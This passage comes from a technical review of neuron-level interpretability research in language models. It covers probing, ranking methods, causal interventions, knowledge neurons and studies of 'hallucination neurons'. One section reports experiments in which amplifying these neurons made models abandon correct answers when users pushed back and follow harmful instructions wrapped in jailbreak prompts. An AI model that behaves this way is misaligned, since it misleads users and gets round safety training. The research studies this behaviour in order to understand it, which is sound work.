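If the classifier minimises squared error, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each neuron and the label. With two classes, this makes it proportional to the difference between the class means. The mean-difference ranking, the simplest method in sparse probing, therefore ranks neurons by their pattern without training a probe. For logistic regression or a probe with a penalty, the match is only approximate.

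Haufe and colleagues tested filters and patterns on simulated data for which they knew the true pattern. An 8 × 8 grid of channels contained a signal, random noise and a strong distractor that overlapped with the signal in one corner. Averaged over 100 datasets, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76. Converting any of the three filters into a pattern gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, and each channel's covariance with the label did about as well.

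All the filters put large weights on a corner that contained the distractor but no signal. These misleading weights were stable from one dataset to the next and would have passed a significance test. So although repeating a selection on new samples helps rule out neurons chosen by chance, it would not reveal a neuron that the probe uses only to cancel noise.

Even in a sparse probe, the number of non-zero weights is a poor measure of how many neurons carry a feature. A probe can read a feature from a few neurons when many others also carry it, and it may need many non-zero weights to isolate a feature that only one neuron carries.

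Patterns also have limits, because they highlight every neuron that varies with the label, whatever the reason. If most politicians in a dataset are men, a neuron for gender will appear in the pattern for "politician". In the simulation, the correlation of each channel with the label matched the true pattern less well (0.87) than covariance did, because correlation was low wherever the distractor was much stronger than the signal. For neurons, mean difference corresponds to covariance and measures how much the feature changes a neuron's activation. The F-statistic corresponds to correlation and measures how reliably the activation indicates the feature.

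### Good probe or good ranking?

Dalvi and colleagues, Durrani and colleagues, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues all trained a probe, used it to rank the dimensions, and then judged the ranking by how accurately the same kind of probe could predict the feature from the top k. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this accuracy also depends on how strong the probe is, so it can be high for a poor ranking or low for an excellent one.

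To separate them, they tested every ranking with every probe. They ranked the hidden-state dimensions of multilingual BERT in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by the greedy search with a Gaussian probe, and by mean difference, which they call Probeless. They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly least useful dimensions came first, and added a random ranking. They trained a linear and a Gaussian probe on up to 150 dimensions from each of the seven rankings. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes (not all of which occur in every language) and three layers.

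In almost half of these combinations, the results were as one would hope. All three rankings beat the random one, which beat all the reversed ones. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking:

- In one group, once k was large enough, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own ranking.
- In the other group, the Gaussian probe broke down, and the linear probe beat it with a random or reversed ranking.

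It is a mistake to compare two rankings using two different probes. In the first group, the usual procedure would have led a researcher to conclude that the Gaussian method ranks dimensions better, but the Gaussian probe would have scored higher even with its ranking reversed. The rankings were still useful, because each probe did significantly better with any of the three than with a random order, and better with a random order than with a reversed one.

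Some of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this by selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Each distinct word is assigned a random label, as in Durrani and colleagues' memorisation test. A probe that scored 95% on tense and 90% on random labels would have a selectivity of 5 points, so its accuracy on tense would be weak evidence that the dimensions encode tense.

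Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one in every combination, whichever ranking it used, even though the researchers had dropped attribute values with fewer than 100 distinct words to make memorisation harder. A likely reason is the Gaussian probe's flexibility. With 150 dimensions, it estimates 11,325 variances and covariances for each value of an attribute, while a linear probe has 150 weights and a constant. Most of the part-of-speech tasks were in the group where the Gaussian probe won with poor rankings. Many words in these tasks belong to small closed classes, such as pronouns, where memorisation helps most.

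When both rankings were tested with the same probe, the Gaussian ranking was better for small sets of dimensions and the linear ranking was better for large ones. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that, besides being limited by greedy search, the Gaussian method skips informative dimensions that don't follow a Gaussian distribution, because adding them does little to improve its own probe.

Probeless usually came third, as one would expect from Haufe and colleagues' distinction. Scoring dimensions one at a time is a disadvantage for predicting the label, but it doesn't mean that the top dimensions encode the feature less strongly. Probeless did best on multilingual BERT when Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked dimensions and observed the model's output.

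### What a proof of optimality settles

Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as a way to avoid this pitfall. If an algorithm has proved that no other set of k neurons would give a linear probe a lower loss, a poor score can't result from a poor ranking of neurons. They add that a probe with very few weights has little capacity to memorise.

The argument works for small k, but the proof holds only for one dataset, one strength of the L2 penalty and one type of probe, so a spurious clue in the data can determine the optimal set. The filter and the one-minute limit in the experiments restrict the proof further.

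The proof also doesn't extend to the individual neurons in the set. An exact search of the toy layer at k = 2 could return A and C, a provably optimal pair, even though C carries no information about the label. Optimal sets of different sizes don't necessarily form a ranking either. If neuron D is added to the toy layer, the best single neuron is D but the best pair is A and C, so no ranking can have D first and A and C as its top two.

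At k = 1, most of these difficulties disappear. A researcher can test every neuron in the layer, and the probe can't use a second neuron to cancel noise in the first. Its one weight and constant only determine where the cutoff lies and how sharply the predicted probability changes around it. The score therefore measures how well that neuron predicts the label on its own, although many other neurons may do equally well.

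### Judging rankings by agreement

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, looked for a way to compare rankings without a probe. They tested six methods on the hidden-state dimensions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three were linear probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, or both (the elastic net). The others were Probeless, the Gaussian method and IoU. IoU counts a dimension as active when its value exceeds a threshold, and measures how closely the words that activate it match the words that have the feature.

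They first showed why probe accuracy is a poor way to compare neuron rankings. A linear probe predicting part of speech from BERT's representations was 81% accurate with 30 random dimensions and 92% with 100. With dimensions chosen by the best ranking, accuracy was 95% and 98%, so the ranking's lead over random selection shrank from 14 points to 6.

Since no one knows the correct set of neurons for a concept, Fan and colleagues measured how far each method agreed with the others. Their basic measure divides the number of dimensions that two top sets share by the number that appear in either:

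$$o(S_1,S_2)=\frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}.$$

If two top-ten lists have five dimensions in common, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. A second score, NeuronVote, is a method's overlap with a single list that combines the rankings and gives more weight to dimensions near the top. The table compares probe accuracy with NeuronVote for parts of speech in BERT. A dash means the accuracy test did not include the method.

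| Ranking | Accuracy with top 30 | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | – | 0.514 |
| L1 penalty | 0.93 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.365 |
| L2 penalty | 0.95 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | – | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.021 |

The L2 ranking has the highest accuracy but one of the lowest agreement scores. Fan and colleagues suggest that it does well on accuracy because the test is itself a linear probe, and that an L2 penalty gives high weights to correlated dimensions with redundant information. Probeless had the highest NeuronVote score in eight of the nine reported combinations of model and layer for parts of speech. In one comparison, its overlap with the elastic net was 66%. This overlap suggests that many of the dimensions with the largest weights differ between the classes rather than just cancelling noise.

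Weight-based rankings were less reliable in BERT's last layer. The elastic net's score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger correlations between dimensions in the last layer. Such correlations change how a probe distributes weight among dimensions but do not affect each dimension's mean difference.

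Methods that agree can still be wrong. Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalty, so they can outvote a method that works differently. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could skew the result, and that a method that found a completely different set of informative neurons would score badly. This may have happened to the Gaussian ranking, which agreed least with the others despite doing best on small sets of neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's tests.

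## Testing whether the model uses the neurons

A neuron can predict a feature better than any other neuron in its layer and still have no influence on what the model writes. A probing result is often taken to support three separate claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

- **The neuron predicts the feature.** A probe tests this on held-out text, without touching the model.
- **The model's output depends on the neuron.** To test this, a researcher changes the neuron's activation while the model runs and checks whether the output changes.
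- **The output depends on the neuron for that feature in particular.** The output must then change in the way the feature predicts, for example from a plural verb to a singular one, and stay the same in other respects.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a neuron in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small for which a version of the first claim holds but the second hardly does. When the neuron is strongly active, a particular group of other neurons in the layer tends to be active too, so it reliably indicates what the layer is doing. But setting it to zero changed the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) by less than 0.1%.

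### Five ways to change an activation

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 after singular subjects and 7 after plural ones, and the two are equally common. In one sentence with a plural subject, its activation is 7.2. The table shows what five common interventions would do to that activation and why their results can mislead.

| Intervention | New value | If the output stays the same | If the output changes |
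|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | Other neurons may supply the same information | The model may need the neuron's usual level of about 6, whatever the subject's number |
| Set to the mean | 6 | The neuron may still make a useful constant contribution | The useful variation may have nothing to do with number |
| Scale, here by 2 | 14.4 | Later layers may already respond as strongly as they can at 7.2 | The value may never occur in ordinary text, so the disruption may be general |
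| Shift by the difference between class means | 5.2 | Other neurons may still indicate a plural subject | The class means may differ because of something correlated with number |
| Copy from a singular sentence | 4.9 | Other neurons may still indicate a plural subject | The two sentences may differ in more than number |

Redundancy can hide the effect of any of these changes, and later layers may compensate for them. To check for compensation, one can hold later layers at their normal values, as Quirke and colleagues did with their German neuron. If changing the neuron then has a clear direct effect on the output, but has no effect when the later layers run freely, the later layers are probably compensating.

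A null result can also occur because opposite effects cancel out. Balogh zeroed five neurons that supplied 54% of the size of the layer's output on the tokens where they were most active. Perplexity rose by only 0.2% overall, but it rose by 2.4% on less predictable text and fell by 0.4% on highly predictable text. Balogh judged predictability by how many of seven other neurons were active.

Positive results are hard to interpret when the new activation is abnormal. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, warn that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value could cause severe damage by itself. In their image classifiers, replacing activations with their averages did more damage than zeroing them, possibly because ReLU units are often exactly zero. If a unit's activation is 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, its average of 1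 never occurs.

Copying an activation from another input guarantees that the value is one the model produces, although it may not fit with the other activations around it. Copying can also be used to repair a damaged run. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name a fact's subject until the model answers wrongly, then restores one internal state from the undamaged run to see whether the right answer returns. This tests whether the restored state is enough to recover the answer, whereas zeroing tests whether the model can do without it. Causal tracing restores whole hidden states, but both kinds of test can also be run on neurons, as Yao and colleagues did in their agreement study.

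### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov warn against confusing a good probe with a good ranking, and also against assuming that a model uses the information a probe can find. To avoid the second mistake, they changed the top-ranked hidden-state dimensions in layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT and then ran the remaining layers. They masked no words, so the model's task was essentially to reproduce its input.

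Errors alone would show only that the model used the dimensions for something. Antverg and Belinkov therefore also measured how often the output kept the word's lemma (its dictionary form) but changed the attribute's value. In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not. They report these changes as a share of all predictions.

Zeroing dimensions was almost useless. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not increase the error rate. Zeroing 600 to 700 made the model produce many errors, but these were mostly meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the supposedly least important dimensions first worked better than starting with the most important ones.

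They had much more success when they shifted dimensions towards the average for another value of the attribute, much as Bau and colleagues had done to control translations. To change a word from value z to value z′, they applied

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j+\alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\big),$$

where h_j is dimension j of the word's representation and q_j(z) is its average over words with value z. The step size α_j was 8 for the top-ranked dimension and decreased down the ranking.

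For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions by mean difference caused errors in 49% of predictions. About three quarters of these errors (37% of predictions) were same-lemma changes, the intended kind. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions caused errors in only 1% of predictions, and none were same-lemma changes. Redundancy is a likely explanation for the difference, because the 718 dimensions left after zeroing may still indicate the original gender, while a large shift can outweigh them.

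The table gives the percentage of same-lemma changes at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping much. The number of dimensions shifted is in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear probe weights | Gaussian probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29 (50) | 25 (80) | 37 (50) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
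| English number, layer 12 | 11 (130) | 4 (60) | 17 (110) |

Mean difference usually did best here, although it had usually trailed in probing, and the Gaussian ranking generally did worst. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as mean difference. Mean difference also caused more errors of other kinds, so the dimensions it ranks highest seem to affect more than the target attribute.

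However, the comparison favours mean difference, because each shift is proportional to the difference between class means. Ranking by mean difference therefore selects the dimensions that the formula will move furthest. A fairer test would give every ranking the same total change. The steps were also very large. With α = 1, a dimension's average moves to the other class's average, and with α = 8 it overshoots by seven times the original distance. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 because smaller steps produced few same-lemma changes, while larger ones produced more errors of other kinds. The results show that changing these dimensions can control the attribute, but not that their ordinary variation affects it.

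### Predictive neurons with little effect

Gurnee and colleagues found less evidence that the model uses the neurons that predict facts about people. They had used probes to find individual neurons that predicted a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person was alive. They then gave the model a few worked examples and asked it to classify people by these properties. Removing the neurons one at a time had very little effect on its performance, whereas removing a context neuron from a small model had clearly raised its loss on French text.

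They offer two explanations. The model may have computed the fact earlier, and the neuron merely responds to it. Or several neurons may do the same job, so removing any one of them has little effect. Removing larger groups of neurons would help distinguish these explanations. If the neurons are redundant, performance should fall once enough of them are removed. If they only respond to a fact that the model has already passed on by another route, removing all of them should still have little effect. Classification performance is also a coarse measure, since the probability of the right answer can fall a lot before another answer becomes more likely.

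Morcos and colleagues had found a similar gap between selectivity and importance in image classifiers. They scored each unit by

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_−max is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then zeroed units one at a time and measured the damage.

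In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed none. The results were similar when selectivity was replaced with mutual information, which also gives credit to units that carry information about several classes.

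These units responded to the classes that the network had to output, and Morcos and colleagues caution that they didn't test selectivity for other features. Removing one unit at a time can also miss that unit's role if other units do the same job. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a later study that confirmed the result for single units, but found signs that selective units are useful by removing many of them together.

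Another approach is to change how the network is trained. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for class selectivity to the loss. They showed that networks don't need to learn selective units and that such units can make them perform worse. These experiments test whether networks need selectivity to perform well, but a particular trained network could still depend on its selective units.

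### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, chose neurons by their effect on the output from the start. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and looked for MLP neurons that increased the probability of the right answer. Let ā be a neuron's normal activation and P(a) the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is a. Their score is

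$$\text{Attr}=\bar a\int_0^1 P'(t\bar a)\,dt = P(\bar a)-P(0).$$

They estimated the integral in 20 steps. The second equality follows from basic calculus and means the score is the probability lost by zeroing that neuron alone.

For each fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across differently worded prompts, which should exclude neurons that respond to the wording. It adjusted the cutoff to leave an average of two to five neurons per fact, so the small final average of 4.13 is partly a result of the procedure. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations.

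Zeroing a fact's neurons reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop is weak confirmation, because the score used to select the neurons already measures the effect of zeroing them. The neurons' activations on new text are more independent evidence. They averaged 0.485 on web text that mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer masked, but 0.019 on text that mentioned only the subject.

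Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular determiners "this" and "that" and another for the plural ones "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict plural words, including words such as "several" that they had not used to find the neuron. It also made BERT less likely to predict "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together, rather than grammatical number itself.

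Zeroing such neurons reversed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which editing knowledge neurons changed 1.66% to 47.86% of facts, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

The two sets of results are compatible. A 29% fall would reduce a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which leaves the answer in first place unless another word has a probability above that. Both groups found neurons that affect the output. They disagree about whether those neurons can be said to store a fact when their effect is often too small to change the answer and extends to related words. Storage may also be redundant. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) describes distinct sets of neurons that store the same fact, in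 which case removing one set should often leave the answer unchanged.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still counts Dai and colleagues' work and later editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs store facts. But Balogh argues that, at least in GPT-2 Small's last layer, the method finds neurons that regulate the output in general. Across 20 prompts about different facts, eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points.

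That increase is surprising, because zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The top 20 must have included neurons with negative scores, or their effects must have interacted when Balogh removed them together. The finding also doesn't carry over easily to BERT. If Dai and colleagues had mostly found general-purpose neurons, facts about different relations would have shared far more than 0.09 neurons on average. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

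### Controls for a causal claim

The simplest control is to apply the same intervention to the same number of random neurons from the same layer. Morcos and colleagues found that removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones, so the layer matters. Repeating the control with many random sets of neurons shows how much the effect varies by chance. Armstrong and colleagues compared their language neurons with random ones in this way.

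Random neurons can be too weak a baseline, because many are nearly inactive on any given input and zeroing them changes almost nothing. For example, Dai and colleagues tried to rewrite facts by editing the output weights of each fact's knowledge neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But an edited output weight has no effect if its neuron is inactive, so the comparison may show that knowledge neurons are active on the relevant prompts, rather than that they originally stored the answer.

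A better comparison uses neurons with similar activation sizes. Dai and colleagues came close to this in their zeroing experiment by also zeroing neurons chosen for high activation. On the web text about each fact, those neurons had an average activation of 2.47, about five times that of the knowledge neurons. Zeroing them reduced the probability of the right answer by only 1.5%, so activation size can't explain the 29% fall.

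Activation size still ignores the output weights. Zeroing neuron i removes the vector a_i v_i from the MLP's output, so it would be more precise to match neurons by

$$|a_i|\,\|v_i\|.$$

For a shift, the relevant quantity is the change in activation multiplied by the same length. Antverg and Belinkov's reversed rankings, which barely affected the output, were not matched this way. Reversing the mean-difference ranking selects dimensions whose class means hardly differ, so the formula barely changes their values.

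Off-target tests check whether the neurons matter for that feature in particular. Dai and colleagues tried to erase four relations by setting the output weights of 20 neurons per relation to zero. The table shows how much perplexity rose on the erased relation and on other relations.

| Erased relation | Increase on that relation | Increase on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 106.6% | 1.1% |
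| Citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 141.2% | 10.1% |

The effect was fairly specific in each case, but an average over many unrelated facts could hide damage to a few similar ones. Like a probe's negative examples, off-target tests should therefore include close alternatives. "Scattered" was an informative alternative because it is associated with plural nouns but is not a plural word.

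A dose-response curve shows how the effect changes with the size of the intervention. If a neuron promotes an answer, increasing its activation should raise the answer's probability and reducing it should lower the probability, at least within the neuron's normal range. Dai and colleagues' results from zeroing and doubling activations fit this pattern. If changes in both directions do similar harm, the intervention is probably just disrupting the model.

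The number of neurons changed can also serve as the dose. As Antverg and Belinkov shifted more dimensions, same-lemma changes became more common up to a point and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the total number of errors kept rising. Shifting more dimensions beyond that point mostly damaged other information about the word.

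## Whether a selected set is unique: the hallucination neurons

A small set of neurons can predict a behaviour, and changing those neurons can alter it, even when many other sets would work just as well. An L1 penalty is especially likely to make the selected set look unique when it isn't, because it tends to keep only one neuron from a correlated group. The best-studied example is a set of "hallucination neurons" that researchers at Tsinghua University reported in December 2025. Two other groups have since re-examined it.

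### One neuron from a correlated group

Suppose two neurons always have identical activations, and the best prediction is four times that activation. Any two weights that add up to 4 then predict equally well. Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), in *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, compare the penalties on some of the options:

| Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
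|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all three, so the choice between them depends on details of the training algorithm. The L2 penalty is lowest when the weights are equal. Zou and Hastie (2005) proved the general result in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. When variables are identical, L1-penalised regression has no unique solution, but the elastic net gives them equal weights, however small its L2 penalty.

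Real neurons are rarely exact copies, and with near-copies the L1 choice depends on small accidents in the data. Take two neurons on the same scale whose activations have a correlation of 0.98. In one sample of text, neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.70 with the label and neuron 2 has 0.68. In a second sample, these two figures are swapped. Fit a linear probe to each sample by minimising

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{mean squared error})+\lambda_1\sum_i|w_i|+\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

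with λ₁ = 0.1. The weights come out as follows.

| Penalty | Sample 1: neuron 1 | Sample 1: neuron 2 | Sample 2: neuron 1 | Sample 2: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only (λ₂ = 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Elastic net (λ₂ = 1) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The L1 probe selects a different neuron in each sample, although the two neurons are almost equally informative in both. The elastic net keeps both neurons. Zou and Hastie proved that if two variables with correlation ρ have elastic-net weights of the same sign, the difference between the weights is at most a constant times √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, so it shrinks towards zero as ρ approaches 1. The drawback is that the elastic net selects more neurons.

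### How Gao and colleagues selected the neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They had each model answer questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, ten times each with random sampling. To exclude answers that were right or wrong by luck, they kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".

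Next, they scored how much each neuron contributed to the MLP's output on each token. In the notation used earlier, where neuron i has activation a_i and output weights v_i, the score is

$$\text{CETT}_i=\frac{|a_i|\,\|v_i\|}{\big\|\sum_j a_j v_j\big\|}.$$

A neuron that adds a vector of length 2 to an output of length 50 scores 0.04. The score ignores the sign of the activation, so a gated neuron with a strongly negative activation can score highly.

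For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They labelled the answer tokens of false answers as positive and everything else, including correct answers, as negative, so a neuron that was active on every answer would not help the probe. They then trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on neurons from all layers together and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

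They chose the strength of the penalty by maximising the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The number of H-neurons therefore partly reflects this choice, and good TriviaQA performance without them would not be an independent finding.

The two groups of questions probably differ in more than whether the answers are true. Questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten are likely to be more obscure, and the model may be less confident about them. A probe could succeed by detecting obscurity or low confidence, much as Gurnee and colleagues suspected that their falsehood probe detected unexpected text.

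### Accuracy in six models

The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent. The figures in brackets are for probes on the same number of random neurons. All the probes were trained on TriviaQA. NQ-Open contains questions from web searches, and BioASQ biomedical questions. The last column is for questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

| Model | H-neurons per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
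|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
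| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three datasets of real questions, the H-neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 20 percentage points in every model. The sets are tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, H-neurons make up 0.02 per thousand of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, or about nine neurons.

Results on invented entities are much less consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neurons scored 43.1%, worse than both the random neurons and guessing. Gao and colleagues call the neurons robust without discussing this result. In Mistral-7B, random neurons reached 80.9%. The correct response to a question about something that doesn't exist is to decline to answer, and a declined answer probably looks so different from an invented one that many neurons can be used to distinguish them.

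A random baseline also can't show whether the selected set is unique. Most random neurons have little to do with factual questions, so the selected set could easily beat them even if hundreds of other sets would do nearly as well. To find those sets, one would have to remove the H-neurons from the probe's inputs and retrain it, as Donnelly and Roegiest did with the sentiment unit.

### Compliance and base models

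Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models ran. They suspected that hallucination is one form of "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. They therefore measured how often the models did four things:

- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- adopted false information from the prompt
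- abandoned a correct answer after the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- followed harmful instructions wrapped in a prompt designed to get past the model's safety training.

All four generally became more common as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so raising the factor from 0 to 3 added roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Some curves were uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to abandon correct answers rose and then fell.

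Suppression and amplification had opposite effects, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation. But Gao and colleagues don't report scaling random neurons as a control. Tripling the activations of other highly active neurons might also make a model worse at spotting false premises.

They also applied the probes, without retraining, to the base models, the versions that exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random false answer above a random true one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored clearly above 0.5 for all six models on all three datasets of real questions, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models. The H-neurons' weights had also changed less than those of most neurons during the later training. This is good evidence that the predictive signal arises in pre-training. It doesn't show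 that the effect on compliance also arises there, because they scaled the neurons only in the finished assistants.

### Correlated alternatives

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They found two to nine neurons per dataset. In Gemma, AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The MedGemma figures were a little lower.

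They conclude that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison isn't valid because their "gap" of 0.311 on TriviaQA is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original "gap" of 0.149 is the difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. They also say the original figures come from a different model family, although the figures match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B.

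The fairest comparison is between probes trained on TriviaQA in this model, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers. Cavus and colleagues' probe scored 71% on TriviaQA, 65% on NQ-Open and 78% on BioASQ, compared with 77%, 71% and 71% in the original study. Detection therefore replicates, but isn't better overall than in the original. Unlike the original study, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of their "hallucinations" may be cases where the model declined to answer.

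Their main contribution is a set of checks on whether the selected neurons are the only ones that could do the job. These are the results for Gemma:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled selections | Share also ranked high with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
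| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close relative that the probe left out. This makes substitutes likely but doesn't prove they exist. A correlation of 0.7 means two neurons share only about half of their variation, and the shared half might not be the part that predicts hallucination. If a neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, a relative that correlates with it at 0.7 could still be uncorrelated with the label. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have such relatives.

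The low agreement with the L2 ranking would make sense if the neurons belong to correlated groups, because each neuron would then get only part of its group's weight.

Better evidence comes from testing probes on other datasets. The neurons selected on NQ-Open and BioASQ had no members in common, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. At least two separate sets of neurons can therefore predict errors on biomedical questions, although BioASQ's own set does so much better (0.969). (The transfer results come from separate runs, which may have selected slightly different neurons.)

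### How to read low overlap

The overlap column compares selections on five resampled versions of the training data. Each version has as many examples as the original, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Overlap is the fraction of the combined list that the selections share, as in Fan and colleagues' comparison of rankings. Cavus and colleagues treat values below 0.7 as a warning sign, but say their thresholds are rules of thumb.

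Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six. Two random sets of ten from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. Selection with the L1 penalty is therefore far from random, but about four in ten of the selected neurons depend on which examples were in the data.

One remedy is to keep only neurons that are selected repeatedly, as the study of AI-text detection in BERT did with its cutoff of 12 selections out of 15. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) developed this idea into a general method that repeats the selection on many subsamples and gives some control over the number of false discoveries.

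However, correlated variables "split the vote", a problem that *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) addresses. Suppose two nearly identical neurons carry a strong signal, and each selection includes one or the other with equal probability. The signal is present every time, but each neuron appears in only about half of the selections, so a cutoff of 12 in 15 will usually discard both. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) instead compares the subspaces that the selected variables span, so swapping a neuron for a near-copy makes little difference. Low overlap between lists of neurons can therefore mean either that the signal is unreliable or that many neurons carry it reliably.

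### The causal test

Cavus and colleagues also zeroed or doubled the selected neurons and measured the share of questions the models answered correctly. They used 500 questions and five random seeds for each condition.

| Model and dataset | No change | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
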